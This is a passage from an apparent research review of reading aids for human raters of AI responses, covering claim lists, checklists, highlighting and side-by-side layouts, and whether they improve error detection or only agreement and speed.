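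Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. On the largest mazes it reduced this over-reliance, because following a line is much easier than searching a 50-by-50 grid. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

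A final study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They valued the highlighted route about 19 credits more than the written one. A maze without any explanation paid 100 credits.

If the account applies to reading aids, highlights should matter little for the short bridge responses and more for two long legal memos. A claim list could have the same weakness as the written route if raters have to search the response for the passage behind each claim. Paying raters for accuracy might help with any interface. But the mazes were low-stakes puzzles with perfect explanations, and the highlighted route always contained the AI's mistake. Reading aids can leave the mistake unmarked, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test that case.

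### Whether the marked text can settle the question

Easier checking is useful only if the text that people check can show whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In one example, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. Reading that sentence is enough to check the answer. In another, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but someone who reads only the highlights would miss that.

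Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. People with an AI did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification. They did not in 21 of the other 24 tasks. They did in the remaining three, but they did as well when given only the AI's answer and confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were available, so the pattern is suggestive but not an independent test of the theory.

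Verification can also prove one conclusion without being able to prove its opposite. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, a list of claims can prove that a response contains an error if one of them is false, but it can't prove that the response has no errors, because the software may have left out a false claim.

Fok and Weld imagine a maze where someone must decide which of three exits is closest. They predict that showing the route to one exit would not help much, but that showing the routes to all three would. By the same reasoning, raters comparing two responses need to be able to check both. Highlighting "1937" in one response and "1935" in the other shows that at least one date is wrong, but the rater still has to know or look up the correct date.

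Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's written reasoning helps people judge its answers. Nineteen students judged answers to maths problems and were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. In larger tests with AI models as raters, rewriting the reasoning in another style did not help the raters catch errors, but comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointing out inconsistencies did.

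This favours aids that add information, such as RELIC's bars, over aids that only rearrange the text. However, the larger tests changed the wording and not the layout, and AI raters do not get tired and skip paragraphs. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a better layout would help a person who would otherwise stop reading.

People may also ignore evidence that is easy to reach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which explanations and links to sources reduced over-reliance, although few people inspected the sources.

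### A simple model of marked and unmarked errors

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that errors occur evenly throughout a text and that a rater catches every error they read. Without an aid, the rater reads a share q of the text and so catches a share q of the errors. With an aid, the rater reads all the marked text and a share s of the unmarked text. If the marks cover a share r of the errors, the share that the rater catches is:

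r + (1 − r)s

The aid increases the number of errors caught if this is greater than q, which means:

r > (q − s) / (1 − s)

If q is 0.6 and s is 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the marks have to cover more than half of the errors. The table shows what happens to 100 errors when the marks cover 80 of them (r = 0.8) and when they cover 30 (r = 0.3).

| | r = 0.8, no aid | r = 0.8, with aid | r = 0.3, no aid | r = 0.3, with aid |
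|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors caught | 48 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 18 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Unmarked errors caught | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 42 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| All errors caught | 60 | 84 | 60 | 44 |

Of the two aids, the first is a clear improvement and the second does harm. But with either one, the rater catches only 20% of the unmarked errors, compared with 60% without it.

The amount of marked text matters too. If the marks cover 30% of the text, the rater reads that 30% plus a fifth of the rest, or 44% in all, which is about a quarter less than before. Marks placed at random would cover about 30% of the errors, which is the second case in the table. To break even, the marked 30% has to contain half of the errors.

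Moher and colleagues' participants missed some marked targets too, so the break-even point has to use their actual detection rates, which gives (63 − 42) / (89 − 42), or about 45%. But s probably depends on r. If the detection rates had stayed the same when the circles were right only 25% of the time, people would have found about 54% of the Ts. They found 67%, because they searched the unmarked areas more thoroughly.

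This suggests that people can adjust to a poor aid, but these participants had practised on 50 images and learned after each one whether they were right. A rater who never finds out which errors they missed has less chance to learn how much to trust the marks.

### What an experiment has to measure

An overall error detection rate can hide a drop in detection of unmarked errors. In the model, an aid that marks 55% of the errors raises the total detected from 60 to 64 out of 100, while detection of unmarked errors falls from 60% to 20%.

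Experimenters therefore need to report separately how often raters catch marked and unmarked errors, and compare both rates with those of raters who look for the same errors without the aid. If smaller judgements help and the marks don't draw attention away, raters with the aid should catch more marked errors and about as many unmarked ones. If the marks draw attention away, they should catch fewer unmarked errors. If raters read a marked error and still accept it, the marked text may not let them check it, which is the cause Fok and Weld describe.

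Comparing marked errors only with unmarked ones would be misleading, because software may miss the same subtle errors that people do. The cleanest solution is to choose at random which errors the aid marks. The aid should also mark some correct passages, to test whether raters become suspicious of anything marked.

A good aid leaves few unmarked errors to study. If it marks 90% of the errors, a test set with 100 errors contains only 10 unmarked ones, so experimenters may have to add more unmarked errors. If it marks every error, as the highlighted routes did in the mazes, experimenters can't measure the loss.

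## Experiments with claim lists and checklists

When raters used DxHF, the claim-list interface that Shi and colleagues built, their choices matched the reference labels about five percentage points more often than with plain text. The labels were other people's preferences, so the gain doesn't show that raters caught more errors. Other researchers have kept the text unchanged and asked raters to answer several questions before choosing. Raters then agree with each other more, but they are not necessarily right more often.

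### How DxHF presents two responses

DxHF splits each response into sentences. GPT-4o then breaks each sentence into atomic claims, guided by worked examples in which the claims reuse the original wording. One example splits a sentence about drivers into four claims, two of them nearly identical: that the driver must have ideas about what to do, and that the driver must have his or her own ideas about what to do. GPT-4o gets one sentence at a time, so it would probably leave "It" unexplained in "It held that record until 1964", a sentence from the bridge example.

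A second model, a cross-encoder, takes in the conversation together with one claim and scores the claim's relevance from 0 to 1. The interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. The score measures how well a claim answers the user's question but not whether the claim is true, so the interface could easily fade a false statement made in an aside.

DxHF then uses embeddings to find similar claims in the two responses and draws a link between them, labelled with a keyword from GPT-4o. For the bridge responses, a link labelled something like "opening date" would probably connect "May 1937" with "May 1935". That is better than greying out both sentences as a match, but the link would look the same if the dates agreed, so the rater still has to notice the difference.

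When the rater clicks a "decompose" button, the two full responses move to the outer edges of the screen and the lists of claims appear between them. Pointing at a claim highlights the claims linked to it, and pointing at a keyword also highlights the original passages. Claims stay in their original order unless the rater sorts them by relevance.

### A simulation with AI raters

Before recruiting people, Shi and colleagues simulated raters on 50 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. GPT-4o scored helpfulness from 0 to 1. In the baseline it scored each response as a whole, and in the other versions it scored each claim. One of those versions ignored claims with a relevance below 0.3. Another also gave extra weight to claims that had a close match in the other response. The scores then went into this formula:

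P(A preferred to B) = exp(β s(A)) / [exp(β s(A)) + exp(β s(B))]

In this formula, s is a response's score, and β sets how closely the simulated rater's choice follows the scores. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, with equal odds, and as β grows the rater picks the higher-scoring response more reliably. The formula is equivalent to the one for reward models, with the score gap multiplied by β.

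The version that used both relevance and links matched the human choices best at every level of β. When β was below 2, all the claim-based versions beat the baseline. Shi and colleagues take this as support for the decomposition principle, especially for people who are uncertain.

The scoring gives a reason for doubt. Shi and colleagues describe a response's score as the average of its claims' scores, but their formula adds the scores up. Adding rewards the response with more claims, as these invented figures show:

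| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 10 | 8 |
| Score of each claim | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.7 |

B's claims are more helpful, but A has the higher sum. Shi and colleagues reduced this problem by using only pairs whose lengths differed by 30 words or fewer. It remains because two texts of equal length can still yield different numbers of claims, especially if the software lists the same point twice, as in the example about drivers.

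Adding up claim scores also makes simulated raters more decisive. Suppose the whole-text scores are 0.7 and 0.6. At β = 1, the baseline rater picks the better response 52% of the time. If each response has ten claims with the same average scores, the sums are 7 and 6, and the claim-based rater picks the better response 73% of the time. It does better because the gap between the scores is ten times larger, not because it judges more accurately. The baseline rater would do as well at β = 10.

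This effect alone could explain why the claim-based versions did so well at low β and stopped improving above 3. Shi and colleagues instead attribute the plateau to noise, because the simulation treats all claim comparisons equally. If their program took averages, as their description suggests, neither objection applies. Either way, the simulated raters never skip a claim because they are tired, so the simulation doesn't test how a claim list affects reading.

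### The crowd study

Shi and colleagues then recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person made five comparisons with plain text and five with DxHF. The researchers balanced the order, so presumably half of the participants began with each interface. For each pair, participants picked the more helpful response and rated their certainty from 1 to 5.

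Participants' choices matched the reference labels 61.6% of the time with plain text and 66.3% with DxHF, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). With 800 comparisons per interface, that is about 38 more matches with DxHF, or roughly one extra match for every four participants.

When Shi and colleagues excluded the most certain participants, the gain among the remaining 138 was larger, at 6.4 points (p = 0.006). They conclude that DxHF helps most when people are unsure. However, participants rated their certainty while using the interfaces, and some said DxHF made them more confident, so the interface may have influenced who counted as unsure.

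Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, though 95% took less than 200 seconds. People probably spent some of the extra time learning a new tool and some reading the claims as well as the text. Shi and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 10 seconds per response. This is a common precaution in online studies, but they had designed DxHF partly for people who rush, and this removed those who rushed most.

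### What the five points measure

The reference labels come from crowdworkers who had compared the same responses without DxHF. If a crowdworker overlooked a false claim and chose the response that contained it, a participant who noticed the claim in DxHF and chose the other response would be scored as wrong. Shi and colleagues describe the effect as bringing users closer to the consensus view, which is useful to a developer who wants to predict ordinary preferences. But the study didn't include known errors, so it can't show how often users detect errors, whether marked or unmarked.

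The choice of material also limits how far the result generalizes. Shi and colleagues dropped responses of fewer than five sentences, pairs that differed a lot in length, and questions that needed special knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal or what a logical fallacy is. The ten pairs they ended up with were short compared with a legal memo or a research report. Their significance test compares participants, so it suggests that other people would show a similar gain on these ten pairs, but it is much weaker evidence about other pairs.

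Matching the lengths stopped participants from choosing a response because it was longer. But it also means the study can't show what happens when one response yields twice as many claims as the other, and a rater may well take the longer list as a sign of quality. The study also excluded specialist questions, where confident errors are hardest to spot.

However, the study may understate the benefit of claim lists because its texts were short and easy. Participants tended to prefer plain text for simple questions and DxHF for complex ones, and one who preferred plain text "wasn't so distracted by the extra information". In the maze experiments described earlier, highlighted routes likewise helped only on the largest mazes. Claim lists might help more with two long reports, but these ten pairs can't establish that.

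The extra 18 seconds could also explain the gain, since people may judge a comparison better when they spend longer on it, whatever the layout. A third group that used plain text but had to spend as long as the DxHF users would have separated the effect of layout from that of time.

One participant liked the detailed analysis but warned that with DxHF "you do not read the text as a whole" and can miss the overall impression. Shi and colleagues accept that splitting a text may fragment a rater's understanding, and they say DxHF is not suited to judging coherence, tone or style. But they say the claims stay faithful to the original and keep its order, and that raters can always see the full responses and turn the aid off. They also suggest trying other ways of aligning two texts.

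Although raters can read everything, the reply doesn't establish that they do. The study recorded choices, certainty and time, but Shi and colleagues don't report which claims people read, whether they skipped the faded ones, or how often they went back to the full text. The extra matches could have come from careful reading or from a new kind of skipping.

### Removing the links or the shading

In a follow-up study, 36 more people used the full version of DxHF and two reduced versions, one without links between claims and one without shading for relevance. Each person made three comparisons with each version, or 108 per version. The last column converts the reported percentages into approximate counts.

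| Version | Average usefulness rating | Matched the label | Matches out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 4.31 | 66.7% | 72 |
| Without links | 3.94 | 65.7% | 71 |
| Without shading | 3.81 | 63% | 68 |

The usefulness ratings differed significantly. Shi and colleagues also describe the full version as the most accurate, but it beat the others by only one and four matches, which could easily be chance. Participants liked both features, but it is unclear whether either improved their choices.

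The follow-up had no plain-text version, so it can't show what the claims contribute without links or shading. Shading is the feature most likely to make raters skip things, so if a plain list of claims worked just as well, a designer could drop the shading and avoid the risk of hiding an error in pale grey text.

### Questions instead of claims

A checklist divides the judgement of a response into separate questions without changing the response itself. *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea of unit tests from software development, where programmers check a program with many small tests. Its tests are questions about a response, such as whether it explains how a new regulation would affect drones in cities.

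In one experiment, 15 experienced annotators chose between responses to 20 queries. One group chose without guidance. Another first assessed each response against a five-point description of quality. A third group first answered four to eight questions per query, which four experienced annotators had written to check that a response was accurate and supported by the documents it drew on.

| | No guidance | Description of quality | Questions for each query |
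|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Queries with full agreement | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Queries with high disagreement | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The unguided annotators had 71% agreement but a kappa of only 0.04. The counts fit five annotators per group, with agreement measured as the average share who sided with the majority. If so, five people choosing at random would score about 69%, only slightly below the annotators' 71%, because at least three of any five must make the same choice. The unguided annotators' kappa was also far below the 0.47 that CH-Wang and colleagues found for choices between long responses, so these pairs may have been unusually close in quality.

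Annotators who were given questions reached moderate agreement and chose the response that had passed the most tests 89% of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that the questions guided people's decisions. They did not score the choices against a reference label, so their experiment measures agreement, not accuracy. Each group had only five people, so one careless annotator could have changed the results considerably.

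In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) tried a shorter list that stayed the same for every pair. Three annotators compared 200 pairs of creative or other texts, which were randomly split into two groups. For one group, the annotators only chose the better text. For the other, they scored five qualities (how well the text met the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) before giving an overall preference.

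Agreement on the overall choice was five percentage points higher when people scored the separate qualities first. If each group had about 100 pairs, this difference could be due to chance, for instance if one group happened to contain more clear-cut pairs. Agreement on the separate qualities was higher still, which suggests that people differ partly in how they weigh them.

The annotators worked only about 10% more slowly. Quan explains that they spent most of their time understanding the queries and responses, so a few extra scores added little time. The method therefore does not reduce reading. A checklist may even increase it, because a rater who has to say whether a response covers privacy must search for the relevant passage. Alternatively, the rater may go straight to that passage and skip the rest. Neither experiment recorded which happened.

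### Whether agreement means accuracy

If raters make mistakes independently, higher agreement suggests higher accuracy. Based on the counts in the experiment by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, any two unguided annotators agreed on about 54% of queries, and any two guided by questions agreed on about 77%. If every annotator were equally accurate on every query and their mistakes were unrelated, those rates would correspond to being right about 64% and 87% of the time.

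A shared checklist undermines the assumption that raters make mistakes independently, because it can lead them all to the same mistake. If five raters are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they all follow one checklist that points to the better response 60% of the time, they agree on every pair, but the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single rater.

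*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how the content of a checklist affects accuracy. Its dataset consists of difficult pairs of responses, including many in which the worse response is much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Experts wrote two independent drafts of yes-or-no questions for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. Two human raters and Google's Gemini then judged the same 100 pairs twice, once with the experts' questions and once with questions written by Gemini.

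| Rater | Experts' questions | Gemini's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

The human raters lost 31 points when they switched to the AI-written questions, so a checklist can mislead people who follow it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user had asked for sexualised content about a real person. The experts' list included a question about whether the response refused, while an AI-written list included one about whether it supplied the requested details. A refusal was the better response but would fail the AI-written list, so raters who followed that list would agree on the wrong answer.

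The experiment had no condition without a checklist, so nobody knows whether 61% is better or worse than these two people would have done unaided. The AI-written questions may have made the raters do worse, so the experts' questions may not account for the whole difference. The labels were again earlier human preferences, though the researchers had chosen the pairs to be demanding.

Experiments with AI judges distinguish agreement from accuracy more clearly. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI models score news summaries, found the criteria on which they disagreed most, and had one of the five clarify the wording. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (estimated change −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). Clarifying the same number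 of randomly chosen criteria did little to increase agreement among the judges.

On two other datasets, of medical conversations and everyday dialogue, clarification had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. People may respond differently from AI models, but the results on summaries show that clearer shared criteria can lead judges to agree with each other without bringing them closer to the experts.

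### Adding up the answers

Turning raters' answers into a choice can introduce further mistakes. Counting passed questions gives each one equal weight, so a friendly tone can offset a wrong legal deadline. In a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, human annotators could weigh their answers as they liked, but they nearly always chose the response that passed the most questions.

The same researchers tested equal weights with an AI judge on response pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. A single question about whether the response was helpful gave 91.6% accuracy. Eight general questions gave 91.0% with equal weights and up to 93.4% with weights learned from human preferences. Questions that another AI model wrote for each prompt did worse, giving 81.8% with equal weights and 84.8% when the judge used only the first question.

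People's checklist answers can also rank responses differently from their overall impressions. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings of AI responses to 50 instructions. Three experts had given each response an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The ranking by overall score and the ranking by share of "yes" answers had a correlation of only about 0.53 to 0.55 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

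The figure was 0.59 to 0.68 for essays, where different people had given the overall and separate scores and the criteria did not fully match. Huynh and colleagues point out that a simple share of "yes" answers ignores how much each question matters. Some of the mismatch between the rankings is noise, and neither is known to be right. Still, replacing an overall judgement with a checklist can change what raters measure as well as how consistently they measure it.

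Ghafouri and colleagues argue more broadly that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the task. A checklist is a strong cue. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of existing ratings, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, so making a dataset more consistent can also change its conclusions.

Questions written by people aren't always useful either. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists do not always improve AI models' judgements, and that the questions that made those judgements worse often resembled ones written by people.

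Saad-Falcon and colleagues came closest to counting errors in a separate study of 16 AI researchers and engineers. Over one or two days, participants identified an average of 7.4 types of error in AI responses with question-by-question results, and 3.2 with an ordinary AI judge's verdicts. All 16 preferred the questions. But the study had no group that read the responses without AI feedback, and no list of known errors to check participants' findings against.

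In a checklist, an error that no question covers is equivalent to an unmarked error. If the questions cover whether each response gives the tenant a deadline for filing a claim, but not whether the deadline is correct, both responses pass even if one gives the wrong deadline. Five raters could answer every question accurately and agree with each other, yet still miss the error.

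## Experiments with highlighting and side-by-side layout

People who see several outputs side by side tend to notice more differences and agree with each other more often. It is less clear whether they catch more errors, because most experiments with highlighting and layout use outputs whose errors nobody has listed in advance. Researchers therefore rely on agreement, time, or the number of differences and errors people mark, and these measures can conflict. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators took 31% less time per passage and agreed more with each other when they saw three translations on the screen instead of one, but they marked fewer errors.

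### Highlighting words on request

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested an interface that highlights only what the annotator asks for. Their six annotators at Google had spent at least six months judging summaries of web articles. In interviews, the annotators said they wanted text that was easier to read and a quicker way to see where a summary overlapped with its article. The interface therefore let them click a word to highlight every occurrence in the article and the summaries. An annotator who doubted a date in a summary could click it to check whether it appeared in the article. If it didn't, the date might be invented.

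The annotators judged summaries of 500 articles with each interface, three annotators per article. Average agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new one, where it rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items.

The task changed along with the interface, so this doesn't show that highlighting made their judgements worse. With the old interface, annotators picked the best of five summaries. With the new one, they chose as many good summaries as they liked and ranked them, which is harder. The articles were also different, and the annotators were new to the tool. Gooding and colleagues blame the extra mental work and the unfamiliar interface, and say they need another experiment with the same task to isolate the effect of the design.

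According to the usage logs, the six annotators selected 1,836 words across 1,500 judgements, an average of about 1.2 words per judgement. One annotator selected 509 words and another selected none, yet all six said the feature was useful. Gooding and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have felt they had to praise it to keep their jobs.

Average agreement with the others rose from 0.44 to 0.46 for the annotator who never highlighted and fell by between 0.10 and 0.23 for the other five. Six people are too few to establish whether highlighting lowers agreement. The annotator who never highlighted had started well below the rest, and the one who selected 509 words had the highest average agreement of anyone using the new interface.

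Gooding and colleagues also found that agreement was related to how often annotators changed their top choice, which they treat as a sign of uncertainty. Similarly, de Langis and colleagues found in their mouse-tracking data that raters who switched between the two responses at least twice disagreed more often, while re-reading was more common among raters who agreed. A side-by-side layout makes switching easier, but frequent switching may just mean that the pair is hard to judge.

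Satisfaction is a poor guide to performance in other tools as well. In *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), ten bilingual speakers marked translation errors in two annotation tools. They rated the new tool 8.3 out of 10 for clarity and the old one 6.0, but worked at a similar speed and marked a similar number of errors in both. When an annotator moved the mouse over part of one text, the new tool could also show roughly which part of the other text matched it. Some annotators found this distracting and liked being able to turn it off.

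### Colouring similar sentences

Machine-made highlights have more to offer when there are too many outputs to read in full. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, developed positional diction clustering, which finds sentences that use similar words at a similar point in different responses. It scores two sentences X and Y like this:

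similarity = (words of X that appear in Y + words of Y that appear in X) / (words in X + words in Y)

In the Golden Gate Bridge example, the two sentences about the opening share five of their six words, so they score 10/12, or 0.83. The sentences about Joseph Strauss share only three of six words and score 0.5.

The software starts with each sentence in its own group, then goes through pairs of sentences from most to least similar. It merges a pair's groups if the two sentences are close enough in wording and position and at least 70% of the sentences in the merged group come from different responses.

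There are two ways to display the groups. The grid view shows the responses side by side and gives all the sentences in each group the same colour. The interleaved view lists the sentences in each group under one another and greys out any word that repeats the word in the same position on the line above.

The wrong date would be much easier to notice in the interleaved view than in the grid. The grid would probably give "The bridge opened in May 1937" and "The bridge opened in May 1935" the same colour, as if they agreed. The interleaved view would turn the first five words of the second line grey, so the year would stand out.

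Gero and colleagues tested these views, along with highlights for unique words and exact matches, on 24 graduate students. In the main task, participants looked at 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, and had up to ten minutes to list differences between the models. Each person did this once with the new features and once with a plain list, using a different prompt each time.

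Participants listed significantly more differences with the new features, and most found the task easier. They also spent longer on it, averaging 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, and people who spent more time tended to list more differences. Gero and colleagues acknowledge that the features may have helped by keeping people engaged. That would be useful when raters get tired, but it doesn't reduce reading time. The longer lists may also include differences that weren't real or important.

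One participant said the colours led them to skip text, explaining, "If I saw a similar sentence highlighted then I didn't read the sentence completely". This is direct evidence that a reading aid can change which parts people skip, though it comes from only one person. Skipping made sense for that task, because a reader learns little about a model from the fortieth version of the same study tip. But a rater who did this in a pairwise comparison could skip the one sentence with the wrong date.

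Colours can also make people read more closely. In a separate case study, a participant looked for ways two trademarks might be confused. She used the colours to find sentences that made the same point and then compared their adjectives, because one adjective could matter a lot in a trademark dispute. She was less happy with the interleaved view, which took sentences out of context.

The features made no significant difference on an easier task, in which the same students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. Most students could read all nine in a few minutes. The method also had trouble with some material from case-study participants. It highlighted nothing in a set of poems and story continuations that varied too much, and when responses were long and numerous, it found more groups than it had distinct colours.

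*LLMartini* (2025) describes an interface that combines answers from several models into one text. It colours passages that only one model produced, but merges passages with similar meanings and leaves them uncoloured, partly to "indicate high consensus and reliability". If two models repeat the same misconception, the reader gets a signal to trust it. Where the models address the same point but differ in meaning, the interface keeps both versions and lets the reader switch between them with arrows that appear on hover, so a reader who doesn't use the arrows could miss the disagreement.

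*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that merges many outputs into a single graph, in which shared wording forms one path and different wording branches off. Three online experiments, with 40 to 47 people each, compared the graph with a plain list. Participants were more accurate with the graph when they judged which of two sets of outputs was more varied, and more accurate with the list when they looked for specific differences. The tasks tested judgements about the sets of outputs, not about facts in the world. Still, a wrong date is a specific difference, so these results favour leaving the text as it is.

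### Marking errors side by side

Translation is a useful test case because annotators can check each output against a source text. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for professional translators to judge translations of news articles: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and simply choosing the better of two shown side by side. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways.

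| | One at a time, mark errors | Side by side, mark errors | Side by side, choose the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Consistent marking, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Consistent marking, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

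Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose with both side-by-side layouts, but only one of the gains was large. Consistency, or how often a translator who marks an error in wording that two translations share also marks it in the other one, rose much more. With both texts on the screen, the translator can repeat the mark. Consistency also improved between translations that had not appeared together, from about 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. But the measure excludes errors that a translator misses in both texts, so it can rise even if translators get no better at finding errors.

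The error counts are better evidence about detection. For Chinese to English, translators marked 13,275 errors when they saw translations one at a time and 9,779 when they saw them side by side. They marked far fewer style problems side by side, but major accuracy errors, which seriously distort the meaning as a wrong legal deadline would, rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Some of the increase came from relabelling, since translators marked some errors as accuracy errors that they had previously called style or terminology. But Song and colleagues also reviewed 50 passages from one translation system and found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked before.

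This is encouraging, with two reservations. For English to German, the number of major accuracy errors barely changed, from 1,652 to 1,695. The comparison was also unequal, because the translators marked errors one translation at a time in 2023 and side by side in 2024, when they had more experience and had already judged the same translations.

The gain in agreement was also less reliable on longer passages. In the longest third of the English-to-German passages, which averaged 129 words, agreement was 0.23 when annotators marked one text at a time, 0.28 when they marked two side by side, and 0.16 when they simply chose between two. In the longest third of the Chinese-to-English passages, which averaged 53 words, agreement was slightly lower for side-by-side marking than for marking one at a time. Song and colleagues suggest that longer passages may influence annotators because of the load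 of weighing two texts at once. Even these passages were short compared with a typical AI research report.

Zouhar and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison by collecting all the judgements in one campaign and varying only how many English-to-Japanese translations appeared at once. The last row below averages their scores for the nine AI systems and one human translator.

| Translations on the screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
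|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per passage | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Errors marked per passage | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Average gap between two translators' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average score out of 100 | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations side by side, which was fastest and produced the smallest gap between translators. They found little bias from position on the screen, and a translation's score fell by only about half a point when a stronger one appeared beside it.

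The higher quality that Zouhar and colleagues report is mostly higher consistency. Translators marked fewer errors when they saw several translations together, and all ten translators and systems being evaluated scored higher than when their work was shown alone, although the texts were the same. The translators marking errors may have read less carefully, or stopped marking trivial faults after seeing that every version had them. The Chinese-to-English results in the earlier experiment fit the second explanation, because the total number of errors fell while serious errors rose. The number of marks also rose again between two and four translations, when there was more to read, which counts against simple skipping. But Zouhar and colleagues do not report major and minor errors separately, and without a list of known errors the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

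The time saving is also less certain than it looks. Some of it probably comes from reading the source text once for several translations, without skipping anything important. But Song and colleagues found that marking errors side by side took longer per translation. They found a 60% saving only when translators picked the best translation without marking errors.

### Highlights that raters make themselves

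Raters can also do the highlighting themselves, though this adds work. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters mark the passages they liked and disliked in two long responses, and tick reasons for each mark, before choosing the better response. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than choosing without marking passages. The researchers think the extra time was small because raters already had to read both responses carefully and work out their reasons.

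Raters marked 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones. The marks averaged about 80 words each, so they often show which paragraph contains a problem but not which date or claim is at fault. When several raters judged the same responses, they hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the raters did not necessarily disagree, because nobody had told them to mark every good and bad point, and one rater might well have accepted another's marks.

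The marks contained useful information. The researchers had a language model rewrite the disliked passages, then trained it to prefer the new versions. Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain choices. But the researchers did not compare choices made with and without marking, so these results don't show that it helped raters notice more errors or make better choices.

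Rater-made highlights avoid one danger of machine-made ones, because software doesn't direct the rater's attention to particular passages. They also partly record what the rater read. A mark shows that the rater reached a passage and objected to something in it, but the rater may have either skipped an unmarked passage or found no problem with it.

### Difference highlighting on its own

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the effect of adding only difference highlighting when collecting preference data. The nearest evidence comes from designs that changed several things at once. Gooding and colleagues changed the task along with the interface. The DxHF follow-up tested a version without links between similar claims, but every version still broke the text into claims.

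Most recent work does not focus on reducing reading. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed participants two plain responses side by side. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool for humanities scholars who want to annotate two responses closely and so have reason to read more.

*RightDiff* (2026) bases judgements on differences, but its judges are AI models rather than people. An AI model first lists up to six differences between two responses, in order of importance, without saying which response is better. It must include points in favour of each response and support every difference with an exact quotation of up to 20 words.

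A list like this could work for people too, and because it quotes the responses exactly, a wrong date would appear in it unchanged. But raters who relied on the list would miss any difference the model ranked seventh or lower, and any error that both responses share.

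## Highlighting tested on answers known to be right or wrong

When experimenters know the right answers, they can test whether highlighting makes people more accurate or only faster. It usually makes them faster. In one experiment, highlighting supporting facts also made students miss many more wrong answers. Highlighting doubtful text has worked better, though under favourable conditions. People in these experiments judged one text or one AI answer at a time, which is simpler than comparing two long responses.

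### Useful and misleading highlights

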